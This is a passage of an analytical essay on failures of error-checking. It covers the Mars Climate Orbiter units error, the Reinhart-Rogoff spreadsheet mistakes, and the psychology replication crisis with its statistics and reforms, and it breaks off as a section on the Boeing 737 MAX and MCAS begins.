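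Almost any accident can be blamed on a failure of detection, since someone can always think afterwards of a check that would have worked. The case for blaming detection is stronger here, because the navigators had already noticed the discrepancy and the spacecraft was sending data that could have explained it. If the programmers had used the right units, the weak checks would have done no harm on this flight. But the next serious error was unlikely to involve units, so repairing the checks would help later missions more than correcting the units would.

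The distinction is also less clear than it sounds, because reading the specification was both part of writing the program correctly and the first check that could have caught the error.

### Was it "faster, better, cheaper"?

Many critics blamed a broader policy known as "faster, better, cheaper", under which Daniel Goldin, who took over NASA in 1992, wanted more missions with smaller and cheaper spacecraft. NASA's second report says that the Mars programme accepted significantly less money and staff than earlier projects had, and that the orbiter's managers put cost and schedule ahead of managing risk. JPL had almost nobody overseeing Lockheed Martin's work on the spacecraft's subsystems.

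Auditors from NASA's inspector general found similar pressure at the contractor, Lockheed Martin. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company assigned too few people at first and then 80% more than planned for the last two-thirds of the project, and engineers and technicians worked 70 hours a week or more. A few days before the loss, the auditors warned JPL that the rush could lead to engineering decisions based on the schedule. Donna Shirley, the lander's first project manager, had retired because NASA kept adding to the project without adding money. She told Oberg that there was "no one to check and double-check".

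A narrower explanation is that someone skipped a simple check. Comparing the units in a file with the units in its specification takes minutes, so even a project with a small budget can do it.

NASA's independent team defended the "faster, better, cheaper" policy as effective "if properly applied". Three of the six recent missions it examined succeeded, including the Mars Pathfinder landing of 1997. This is weak evidence either way. Two of the three failures were the Mars Polar Lander and the small probes it carried, so they were not independent. Pathfinder had enough staff and adequate margins, and it cost more than the orbiter and lander together. The team also had to write its own definition of the policy because it could not find an official one. Without a definition, the policy's defenders can say after any failure that managers applied it wrongly.

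Low budgets help explain why nobody followed up the warnings, since the project had few navigators, no systems engineer in operations and little contact with JPL's wider pool of experts. They do not explain why a programmer used pounds. The programmers' inexperience may also have been partly due to a lack of money, but the investigators did not show this directly.

### Cost and recommendations

Nobody was hurt. Newspapers at the time put the cost of the orbiter at $125 million. That figure probably includes more than construction, because the inspector general put the contractor's cost for the orbiter and lander together at $121.3 million, after a 44% rise. Other sources, such as Everyday Astronaut's *Metric vs Imperial Units*, give $327 million, which seems too high for the orbiter alone and probably covers both spacecraft, with their launches and operations.

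The board published its first report on 10 November, about three weeks before the lander was due to reach Mars, and focused its recommendations on saving that mission. It told the project to check units throughout the spacecraft's design and operation, and to audit all data passing between JPL and Lockheed Martin against the specifications. It also asked for more navigators, a check of the lander's course against other navigation methods, proper preparation for a fifth course correction, and a single mission manager. It wanted staff to file a formal report on any problem they noticed.

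The board found no systematic analysis of what could go wrong with either spacecraft, so it also wanted a fault tree for the rest of the lander's mission. AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 had left out programming errors, and one for the orbiter would have helped only if the people who made it had thought to include bad data from a ground program.

The lander disappeared during its descent in early December. According to Oberg, the best guess was that it had turned off its braking rockets too early, which an audit of units would not have prevented.

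NASA's second report, in March 2000, compared the orbiter with other troubled projects. Inadequate reviews, poor risk management and insufficient testing each appeared in six of the eight investigations it covered. The board recommended testing under conditions as close to real flight as possible, and it wanted managers to treat risk as seriously as cost and schedule. It also recommended that no review count as complete until the right experts had taken part.

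Unlike the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, the board wanted projects to estimate their risks in numbers. It also wanted NASA to compare those estimates with how missions turned out. If every project launched with an estimated risk below 5% but 30% of missions failed, the agency would know that its estimates were wrong.

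## 2010 to 2013: the Reinhart-Rogoff spreadsheet error

The error that caused the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter was discovered within a week. An error in an economics paper can go unnoticed for years, because relying on it causes no obvious failure.

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with very high public debt had, on average, shrunk slightly. Three years later a graduate student discovered that a formula in their spreadsheet had left out five countries. The error became famous, but it explains only a small part of the difference between their growth figure and the one the student and his professors calculated.

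### The 90% claim

Reinhart and Rogoff (2010), in *Growth in a Time of Debt*, compared economic growth at different levels of public debt. They measured debt as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), a country's annual output, and sorted each country's years into four groups. For 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009, they reported these growth rates:

| Public debt as a share of GDP | Mean growth | Median growth |
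|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 30 to 60% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 60 to 90% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 1.6% |

Reinhart and Rogoff saw no obvious link between debt and growth until debt reached 90% of GDP. Above that level, they reported that median growth was about one percentage point lower and mean growth almost four points lower. They described a similar pattern in emerging economies and in data going back about 200 years. In a 2010 interview quoted in *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (Monck, 2013), Reinhart explained why even one point matters. If a country's population grows by 1% a year, economic growth of 2% raises income per person, while growth of 1% leaves it flat.

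The six-page paper came out in the May 2010 proceedings issue of the *American Economic Review*, one of the most prestigious journals in economics. Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, says that such conference notes were effectively working papers, which economists usually circulate before referees review them. The journal did not require economists to post the data for these notes. Full refereeing might not have caught the error either, because a referee who read only the text and tables could not have seen the formula.

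### Three faults and how they combined

Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reworked the figures with two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin. In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013), they calculated that mean growth was 2.2% when debt exceeded 90% of GDP, not the −0.1% that Reinhart and Rogoff had reported. They attributed the difference to a faulty formula, missing data and the way the pair had weighted the countries.

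The formula averaged rows 30 to 44 of the spreadsheet instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The error removed only Belgium from the group above 90%, where it had 25 years with average growth of 2.6%. Austria and Denmark had no years in that group, and Reinhart and Rogoff had already excluded the relevant years for Australia and Canada.

Those years were part of the second fault. The calculation left out 1946 to 1950 for Australia and Canada, and 1946 to 1949 for New Zealand, although debt was above 90% of GDP in all those years. New Zealand's growth in its four missing years was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8%. Reinhart and Rogoff did include 1946 to 1949 for the United States, whose economy shrank in three of those four years as it demobilised after the war.

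The third alleged fault was the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged growth within each country and then averaged the countries, so each country counted equally however many years it had spent in the group. Britain had 19 years with debt above 90% of GDP, and its growth in those years averaged 2.4%. After the omissions, New Zealand had only one such year, 1951, when growth was −7.6%. Weighting the two countries equally gives an average of (2.4 − 7.6) / 2 = −2.6%, while weighting each year equally gives (19 × 2.4 − 7.6) / 20 = 1.9%.

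Only seven countries were left in the group, so New Zealand's one year had a seventh of the weight in the average. The other six countries averaged 1.2% growth.

Herndon and colleagues recalculated the mean for the top group with different combinations of the faults:

| Faults included | Mean growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Formula only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
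| Missing years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a copying error | −0.1% |

Each fault alone lowers the mean by only 0.3 points, but the missing years and equal weights together lower it by 1.9 points, mostly because of New Zealand. Leaving out four of New Zealand's years would make little difference if every year had the same weight. But because every country has the same weight instead, New Zealand's one remaining year, a terrible one, counts as much as all of another country's years.

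The formula then takes off another 0.3 points. The last 0.1 comes from someone copying New Zealand's −7.6% into the summary sheet as −7.9%. The formula's share varies from 0.2 to 0.5 points depending on which other faults are already present, but it is always less than a quarter of the gap.

### Why it took three years to find

Herndon chose the paper for a course in which Ash and Pollin had every student try to reproduce a published result. He could not reproduce the paper's results. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted historical debt and growth data on their website, but the files did not show exactly which series, years and methods they had used.

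The economist Paul Krugman claimed that other people had run into the same problem. *Reinhart and Rogoff defend themselves* (2013), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, quotes his claim and calls it mudslinging, because anyone could download data from Reinhart's web page in October 2010. The data were public, but the working spreadsheet with the formula was not. Without it, a researcher who got a different answer could not tell whether the cause was a mistake or a different choice of sources and years.

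At least one economist, Dean Baker, had asked for the paper's data much earlier. He emailed Reinhart in 2010 and got no reply. In a 2015 addendum to his FAQ, Rogoff says that Baker's email called Reinhart "the junior author", and that her husband advised her not to answer an insult.

Other critics focused on what the numbers meant. In *The Reinhart and Rogoff magical 90 percent threshold loses its magic?*, the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, recalls having objected that slow growth could cause high debt at least as easily as high debt could slow growth. This objection was important, but nobody could have found the wrong formula by pursuing it.

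Herndon asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their files three times. On 4 April 2013 Reinhart sent him the working spreadsheet and told him to publish whatever he found, though she had no time to discuss it. *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication* (Pollin, 2014) quotes her email. Pollin did not believe Herndon, his student, at first. He recalled thinking, "These are eminent economists and he's a graduate student" (The Fiscal Times, *The Econ Student Who Challenged Reinhart-Rogoff on Debt*). Herndon, Ash and Pollin posted their critique on 15 April.

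In *Reinhart-Rogoff revisited*, Dimitrova argues that coding errors happen and that the greater fault was not opening the data to other researchers sooner. Rogoff replies that only a handful of the several dozen papers in the same volume seem to have posted any data, and that his paper with Reinhart was one of them. That is a fair defence, but it suggests that similar errors in the other papers would have been just as hard to find.

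### Reinhart and Rogoff's reply

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error on the day they received the critique. In a fuller statement the next day, INET's *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they called it "a significant lapse on our part". They denied that it changed their main message, and they rejected the other two charges.

They said the missing years were gaps in a historical dataset they were still building. They had just added New Zealand's figures for the years around the war and had not yet checked whether those were comparable with later ones. In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), a technical reply in the New York Times, they pointed out that they had also left out Spanish data from the 1960s because their sources disagreed. Spain had low debt and fast growth at the time, so including it would have strengthened their case.

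Reinhart and Rogoff defended weighting countries equally as a normal way to stop a few of them from dominating the result. Greece alone had 19 years with debt above 90% of GDP. The econometrician James Hamilton saw no deep flaw in their method and no obvious advantage in the alternative. Growth in one year is related to growth in the next, so 19 years from one country provide less information than 19 unrelated observations would. Herndon and colleagues accept that this could justify giving Britain less than 19 times New Zealand's weight, but they object that Reinhart and Rogoff never explained or defended their choice in the 2010 paper.

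Reinhart and Rogoff also complained that the critics had picked out their most extreme number. The same paper gave median growth of 1.6% for the postwar years and mean growth of 1.7% for the longer period, and they said they had always used the median in public. Even the critics' figures showed growth of 2.2% when debt was above 90% of GDP, against 3.2% in the next lower debt group. They argued that a one-point difference is large if it lasts, and put the loss at roughly 25% of output after 23 years. With compounding, the loss is about 20%, which is still large.

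*Debt Overhangs* (Reinhart, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2012) studied periods since the early 1800s in which debt stayed above 90% of GDP for at least five years, which excludes cases like New Zealand's single year. *Debt, Growth and the Austerity Debate* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013) reports that there were 26 such episodes, lasting 23 years on average, and that growth was slower than at lower debt in 23 of them. Growth averaged 2.3% a year in the high-debt periods and 3.5% otherwise. Rogoff says that the formula error did not affect this later work.

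They argue that ordinary recessions cannot explain such long episodes, so the slow growth is probably not just a cause of the debt. They seem right about recessions, but something else could slow a country's growth for decades and lead it to build up a large debt. The length of an episode does not rule that out.

### The corrected figures and Pollin's answer

Part of the first defence was mistaken. On 17 April, Reinhart and Rogoff wrote that their table for the longer period did not have the same problem. Less than three weeks later, *Errata* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013) reported that the formula had affected both periods, and medians as well as means.

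When Reinhart and Rogoff corrected the formula and changed nothing else except a few blank cells, mean postwar growth when debt was above 90% of GDP rose from −0.1% to 0.3%. Restoring New Zealand's figures for 1948 and 1949, which they now treated as another coding correction, raised it to 1.0%. When they also replaced New Zealand's growth series with one from the country's own historical statistics, the mean reached 2.0%, close to the critics' 2.2%, even though they still gave each country equal weight.

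The two series differ for 1951, the year whose figure had so distorted the result. The original source recorded a 7.6% fall in GDP that year, while the replacement shows growth of about 14 to 16%, followed by a slump in 1952. In the errata, Reinhart and Rogoff said it was not obvious which was right, since New Zealand had both a wool boom and a long dock strike at about that time. Rogoff later called the original figures a probable transcription error.

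Pollin agrees that the formula would not have been worth discussing on its own, but he objects to its combination with Reinhart and Rogoff's other choices. He says they never explained why they kept the early postwar years for the United States, where the data supported their conclusion, but left out the same years for three countries where the data weakened it. He also thinks a major finding should hold up under any reasonable method, and theirs depended on how they treated one small country.

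Pollin uses Reinhart and Rogoff's own corrections to answer the defence based on medians. After the changes to New Zealand's data, median growth was 2.9% when debt was between 60 and 90% of GDP and 2.5% when it was higher, a difference of only 0.4 points. For 2000 to 2009, he and his colleagues found mean growth of 1.3% in the 60 to 90% group and 1.7% in the group above it. This comparison is weak evidence because the top group contained only 31 years of data from four countries.

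Rogoff complains in his addendum that Pollin never explained why the first version of the critique left out results similar to its own. Pollin had in fact cited lack of space. That is not a very good reason, since one sentence on the medians would have shown readers that −0.1% was not the paper's only estimate. Pollin and his colleagues added the medians to the version they published in a refereed journal in December 2013.

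The corrected data partly support the claim that growth is about one point lower at high debt. The corrected medians for the three lower groups are 4.2%, 3.0% and 2.9%, which average 3.4%, or 0.9 points more than the median above 90%. But most of the decline comes when debt passes 30%, and there is little sign of a threshold at 90%. Reinhart and Rogoff said in August 2010 that they had never meant 90% as a sharp line, comparing it to a speed limit. But they had written in their original paper that there was no obvious link between debt and growth below 90%.

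### How far the error was honest

The mistake in the formula was almost certainly honest. It dropped countries by their place in the alphabet, and Herndon and colleagues themselves call the exclusion unintentional. It was also careless, because counting the countries in the average would have exposed it.

The missing data are harder to judge. The gaps for Australia, Canada and New Zealand favoured Reinhart and Rogoff's conclusion, while the gap for Spain worked against it. In April they said they had not yet checked the missing New Zealand data, but in May they blamed a coding mistake, at least for 1948 and 1949. They may have understood their spreadsheet better by then. They would also have had little reason to print a median of 1.6% beside a mean of −0.1% if they had wanted to mislead readers.

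Reinhart and Rogoff missed that warning. In their reply, they thanked the critics for helping to explain why one result was out of line with all the others in the paper. They could have looked for the reason themselves in 2010. Tracing the −0.1% back through the spreadsheet would have led them to New Zealand and probably to the missing rows. Apparently, nobody had verified the work until Herndon opened the file.

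### Did the paper cause austerity?

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many governments cut spending or raised taxes to reduce their deficits, a policy known as austerity. Some critics hold the paper partly responsible. According to an article on the website of the Levy Institute, an economic research centre, the paper helped justify a wave of austerity that caused millions of people to suffer.

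Politicians cited the paper. Reinhart presented its findings to the budget committee of the US House of Representatives in 2011. In a budget plan, the committee's chairman, Paul Ryan, called them "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90% significantly harms growth. The plan offered no other evidence on the point, and the House passed it. According to Herndon and colleagues, George Osborne, who ran Britain's finances, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, also cited the work often.

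Reinhart and Rogoff deny that they called for austerity. They say they consistently advised governments not to withdraw stimulus too quickly and favoured writing off some of the debt in countries such as Greece and Portugal. Pollin replies that he and his colleagues never said the paper was about austerity, only that it gave austerity important support, whatever Reinhart and Rogoff intended.

Citations show that the paper was useful to people who wanted cuts, but not that anyone made cuts because of it. Ryan might have proposed the same budget and cited somebody else, and some European governments were under heavy pressure from lenders.

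Better evidence would include budget plans from before January 2010, when the working paper came out, to show whether governments had already decided to cut. Internal documents might show that an official changed position after reading the paper. Researchers could also compare governments that relied on the paper with others that did not but had similar debts and borrowing costs. If the paper was a major cause, at least some governments should have reconsidered their plans after April 2013.

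The effect of the errors differs from the effect of the paper, because a correct version would still have reported slower growth at high debt, and Ryan could have cited that too. How far the errors misled policy makers also depends on which figure they relied on. NBER's *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), a summary by the research organisation that issued the working paper, led with median growth and said only that average growth fell even more. The errors misled politicians by about 0.9 points if they relied on the median (published as 1.6%, corrected to 2.5%), and by more than two points if they relied on the mean.

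## From 2011: the replication crisis

From about 2011, psychologists and then other scientists realised that many published results did not reappear when someone repeated the study with new data. Anyone with Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet could find the formula that left out five countries, but the replication crisis has no single mistake of that kind. The original papers had passed peer review, and many of them probably contained no mistake that a reviewer could have pointed to.

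Peer reviewers usually read one paper at a time. They do not see the analyses its authors tried and dropped, or other researchers' unpublished studies of the same question. A field can therefore be largely wrong even when every paper in it meets the accepted standard.

In much of science that standard was statistical significance, which usually meant a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers testing an effect that does not exist should get a significant result only 5% of the time, but the share of published findings that are false can be far higher.

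### How many positive findings are true?

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out the share from three quantities:

- R, the prior odds: the number of true hypotheses that a field tests for every false one.
- Power: the probability that a study detects an effect that is real.
- α, the false-positive rate: the probability that a study finds an effect that is not real, usually 5%.

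For each false hypothesis, the field tests R true ones. Studies of the true hypotheses produce power × R positive findings on average, and the study of the false one produces α. The share of positive findings that are true is therefore:

(power × R) / (power × R + α)

Suppose a field tests 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true and 1,000 are false, so R is 0.1. If power is 0.5, the studies detect 50 of the 100 real effects. They also get positive results for 5% of the 1,000 false hypotheses, or 50, so half of the positive findings are true. If power is 0.2, perhaps because the studies are small, they detect 20 real effects but still produce 50 false positives, so 20 of the 70 positive findings, or 29%, are true.

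Nobody in this example has made a mistake. The 5% limit applies to tests of false hypotheses, not to the share of published findings that are false.

Ioannidis then added bias, which he called u. It is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, because of how they designed the study, analysed the data or chose what to report. With R still at 0.1, his formula gives these shares of true findings:

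| Power | No bias | u = 0.1 | u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62% | 36% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 28% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 16% | 12% |

A modest bias does about as much damage as a large loss of power. Larger studies would not fix the problem, since even at a power of 0.8 most findings are false once the bias, u, reaches 0.1.

More research can also make a single positive finding less believable. Suppose ten teams test the same hypothesis with a power of 0.5 and no bias. If the effect does not exist, there is a 40% chance that at least one team will still get a positive result. If readers hear only that somebody found an effect, the probability that it is real falls from 50% with one team to 20% with ten.

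Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that requiring findings to be replicated raises the share that are true. In the example above, if two unbiased and independent studies both find the effect, the probability that it is real rises from 50% to 91% at a power of 0.5, and from 29% to 62% at a power of 0.2. A second study with the same bias would add much less.

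Ioannidis's formula is sound, but the claim in his title depends on the values put into it. He estimated that a positive finding from a well-run randomised trial is true about 85% of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working beforehand. For exploratory epidemiology with good power, his estimate was about 20%. Both estimates assume values for the prior odds (R) and the amount of bias (u), which are hard to measure.

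Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect. They objected that Ioannidis's proof was partly circular, because his model allowed even good studies to provide only modest evidence. Ioannidis replied that his estimates of the probability that a finding is true ranged from 0.1% to 85% depending on the type of research, and that most findings outside large randomised trials would probably be false even without bias. His reply does not fully answer the objection, because the claim about findings outside large trials still requires low prior odds or low power.

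The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) points out. Many effects are real but smaller than the original study reported, so a published finding can be right about an effect's direction but badly wrong about its size.

### How honest analysis produces false findings

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed how easily false positives can arise. It reported an experiment in which students listened either to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece. According to their dates of birth, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.040).

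A song cannot change a person's age, but the experiment was real and every statement in the report was true. What mattered was the information Simmons and colleagues had left out:

- They had also played a third song to some students and dropped that group, so the full sample was 34 and not 20.
- They had asked ten other questions, such as how old the students felt and how much they would enjoy eating at a diner.
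- They had checked the results after roughly every ten students, with no rule for when to stop.
- They had adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

The short version met the reporting standards of the time. Even a careful reviewer could not have discovered how much the result depended on the fathers' ages.

Simmons and colleagues then used simulations to measure how much such choices matter. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 sets of random data with no real effect and counted the sets in which at least one permitted analysis was significant at the 5% level.

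| Choice open to the researcher | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two combined | 14.4% |
| The first three combined | 30.9% |
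| All four combined | 60.7% |

Researchers who started with 10 observations in each group and checked the data after each new observation per group, stopping at 50, got a false positive 22% of the time. Many psychologists believed that checking early did almost no harm.

At a false-positive rate of 60.7% and prior odds of 0.1, at most 14% of positive findings would be true, even if the studies detected every real effect.

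The simulations show what flexible analysis can do, but not how often researchers used all four choices. *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many later articles cited the 2011 paper to suggest that psychology had a high rate of false findings. The 2011 paper could not establish that rate, and estimating it required repeating many published studies.

### One hundred psychology studies repeated

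For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies. Its 270 contributors chose them from 2008 articles in three leading psychology journals. They usually repeated the last experiment in an article and picked one key result to test. They asked the original authors for their materials and for comments on the plan, and they registered each plan publicly before collecting data. A second analyst then reproduced each analysis.

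Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects were real and as large as reported, about 89 of the replications should have been significant. Only 35 (36%) were. The average effect fell by half, from 0.40 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. About 25% of the results in social psychology replicated, compared with 50% in cognitive psychology.

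Some of the 64% of original findings that failed to replicate may still be true. When journals publish mainly significant results, the published effects tend to be too large, because a small study often reaches significance only if chance has exaggerated the effect. A replication designed to detect the exaggerated effect can easily miss the smaller, real one.

Other measures of success produced different rates. The teams judged that 39% of the results had replicated. When the Open Science Collaboration pooled each original study with its replication, 68% of the effects were significant, but that method assumes the original results were unbiased, which was the point in doubt.

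### The dispute over the result

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, alleged three statistical errors and argued that the data were consistent with high reproducibility. They also argued that some replications had departed too far from the original methods, which biased them towards failure, and pointed out that the original authors had not endorsed every replication plan.

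A lack of endorsement is only weak evidence that a replication was bad. The psychology blogger deevybee (2018) objected that the unendorsed group included cases in which the original authors had not replied. Authors might also withhold support for other reasons, such as doubting that their own result would hold up.

The argument was also about how often replications should fail by chance. In 47% of the studies, the Open Science Collaboration had found that the original effect fell within the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the new data. Lakens (2016) thought using this measure had probably been a mistake, because it has no reliable benchmark and is very easy to misread, as he thought Gilbert and colleagues had done. An imprecise replication has a wide interval, so it can count as a success even if it finds almost no effect.

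Forty-four members of the project replied in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (2016) that the critics had misunderstood some of the statistics and drawn causal conclusions from correlations. They also conceded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and that neither was yet warranted. Gilbert, King and colleagues, in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, welcomed this as agreement that there were no grounds for pessimism, though the project members had equally rejected the critics' claim that reproducibility was high.

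The critics were right that one failed replication proves little, and that 100 studies from three journals could not represent all of psychology. Their explanation of the failures was less convincing. The strength of the original evidence predicted replication better than either team's experience did. This is only a correlation, but flexible analysis and selective publication would produce it.

### The 2026 projects

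A much larger test, called SCORE, appeared in April 2026. The programme started in 2019 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its 865 researchers drew on 3,900 social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018. A participant quoted by Karolinska Institutet (2026) called SCORE the world's largest project on the reliability of scientific results.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. Other researchers reviewed the plans in advance, and the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The usual test of replication is a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, and 49% of the papers passed it. About 40% showed no significant effect, and nearly 10% showed a significant effect with a different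 pattern. The median effect size was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

The replication rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures, which gave rates from 29% to 75%. They also stress that a failed replication does not prove the original wrong, and that even a successful one may repeat a fault in the original's measure or design.

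Some of the replications used existing data that the original authors had not analysed, so nobody had to recreate an experiment. Their success rate was 51%, against 48% for replications that collected new data. If badly recreated experiments were the main reason for failure, the gap should probably have been larger. But the two groups covered different mixes of fields, so the comparison is only suggestive.

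SCORE also tested whether results could be reproduced by rerunning the original analysis on the original data. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske and colleagues (2026) obtained the authors' data for only 24% of 600 papers. They assessed 143 papers, rebuilding the data for some of them from public sources. About 54% reproduced precisely and 74% to within 15% of the reported figures.

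The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately when their authors had shared both data and code, compared with 38% when analysts had to rebuild the data. Herndon also had to rebuild the data before Reinhart sent him her spreadsheet. When analysts work from rebuilt data, a failure to reproduce a result may only mean that the published description was incomplete.

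A third team gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five analysts, who chose their own methods. Only 34% of their analyses produced nearly the same result as the original, and 74% led to the same conclusion. Most of the rest found no effect or were inconclusive, while 2% found the opposite effect. Their disagreement shows how much room for choice there is even when analysts have no finding of their own to defend.

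Peer review normally included none of the three kinds of check. A paper that passed one was not much more likely to pass another, so using them together would catch more errors than if their results were closely related.

Reviewers might have done better if journals had asked them whether findings would replicate. In SCORE, groups of people predicted this correctly 76 to 78% of the time, while three automated methods were not consistently effective. Many researchers could apparently tell which findings were doubtful, but a journal that asked only whether a paper met the usual standards would not have learned of their doubts.

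### Honest practice and fraud

The crisis also included fraud. In 2011 Tilburg University investigated the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who had invented data for years. His case and the Beatles experiment became public within weeks of each other, which made it easy to confuse fraud with honest error.

Fraud seems much less common than flexible analysis. In a 2009 review of surveys, Daniele Fanelli found that about 2% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at the results. Scientists are more likely to hide fraud than a practice they consider normal, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even so, fraud is unlikely to explain why half of all replications fail.

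Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity and the wish for a significant result. A researcher must decide, for instance, which reaction times are too slow to count. In about 30 articles, the three psychologists found cut-offs ranging from 1 to 5 seconds, along with several statistical rules, all defensible. People are good at persuading themselves that the convenient choice is also the correct one, and the psychologists say they had often done this themselves.

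Some scientists misunderstood the statistics. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) begin a later article by quoting a 2012 paper that cited their work to justify a small sample, arguing that an unnecessarily large one could have led to a false positive. This is wrong, because when researchers fix the sample size in advance, a larger sample does not raise the false-positive rate, and it makes a real effect easier to find. The 2012 researchers explained their reasoning openly, which makes an attempt to deceive unlikely.

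Most flexible analysis before 2011 looks like honest error, and much of it was careless. It biased results towards the hypothesis even when the researchers sincerely believed that every choice was right.

Ignorance has become a weaker excuse over time. A researcher who knows that repeated testing makes false positives more likely, but still tries 20 analyses and reports one as if it had been planned from the start, is deliberately misleading readers. Simmons and colleagues wanted journals to make authors list every measure and condition, partly because anyone who wanted to hide one would then have to lie.

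### What harm did it do?

The best-documented damage from the replication crisis is to the research itself, and no particular patient or accident shows the harm. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of 166 links between genes and common diseases that scientists had studied at least three times, of which only six replicated consistently. Two industrial laboratories reported that they could reproduce just 11% and 25% of landmark findings in cell biology, but they didn't give the details others would need to check. The New York Times (2026) reports that in another project, fewer than half of 50 experiments in cancer biology held up.

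Scientists who built on those findings presumably wasted time and money. *The Economics of Reproducibility in Preclinical Research* (Freedman, Cockburn and Simcoe, 2015) estimates the financial loss at about $28 billion a year in the United States. The paper assumes that about half of preclinical research, the laboratory work that comes before trials in people, cannot be reproduced. It also counts all spending on that irreproducible research as lost, although a flawed study can still produce useful data or methods.

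Harm to the public is even harder to establish. Simmons and colleagues warn that false findings can lead to ineffective policies, and such findings may also lead doctors to choose worse treatments. The mass replication projects did not trace any injury to a false finding. Doing so would be as difficult as linking Reinhart and Rogoff's paper to austerity.

### Preregistration and registered reports

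Two reforms address flexible analysis. In preregistration, researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data, so that readers can compare the plan with the paper. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result, which also keeps the journal from favoring positive findings.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The main hypothesis succeeded in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for replications or for ideas they already doubt. But to be right 96% of the time, psychologists would need nearly perfect hunches and studies with very high statistical power, so the selection of positive results probably explains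 much of the ordinary articles' success rate.

A similar change occurred in medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Better routine care may also have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

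Neither comparison shows that findings from preregistered studies replicate more often. SCORE cannot settle whether they do, because the papers it examined were published between 2009 and 2018, before many journals had changed their rules. The Center for Open Science says only that the reforms might have helped since then.

Preregistration also doesn't prevent or catch a wrong formula or a copying mistake. Simmons and colleagues doubted that open data would solve flexible analysis, because few readers have time to rerun an analysis. Open data is much better for catching the kind of mistake Herndon found. Miske and colleagues report that papers were more reproducible in journals that required authors to share their data.

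## 2012 to 2020: MCAS and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

MCAS was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. It forced two nearly new aircraft into dives that their pilots could not stop. This harm is easy to document, whereas nobody has traced an injury to a particular false finding in psychology.

| Flight | Date | Time in the air | MCAS activations | Deaths |
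|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610, from Jakarta | 29 October 2018 | 13 minutes | More than 20 | 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, from Addis Ababa | 10 March 2019 | 6 minutes | 4 | 157 |

Together the crashes killed all 346 people on board. A diver also died while searching for the Lion Air victims.

Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee investigated for 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote the report, so its judgements come from one party, but it relies heavily on Boeing's own emails and design documents.

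### Why Boeing added MCAS

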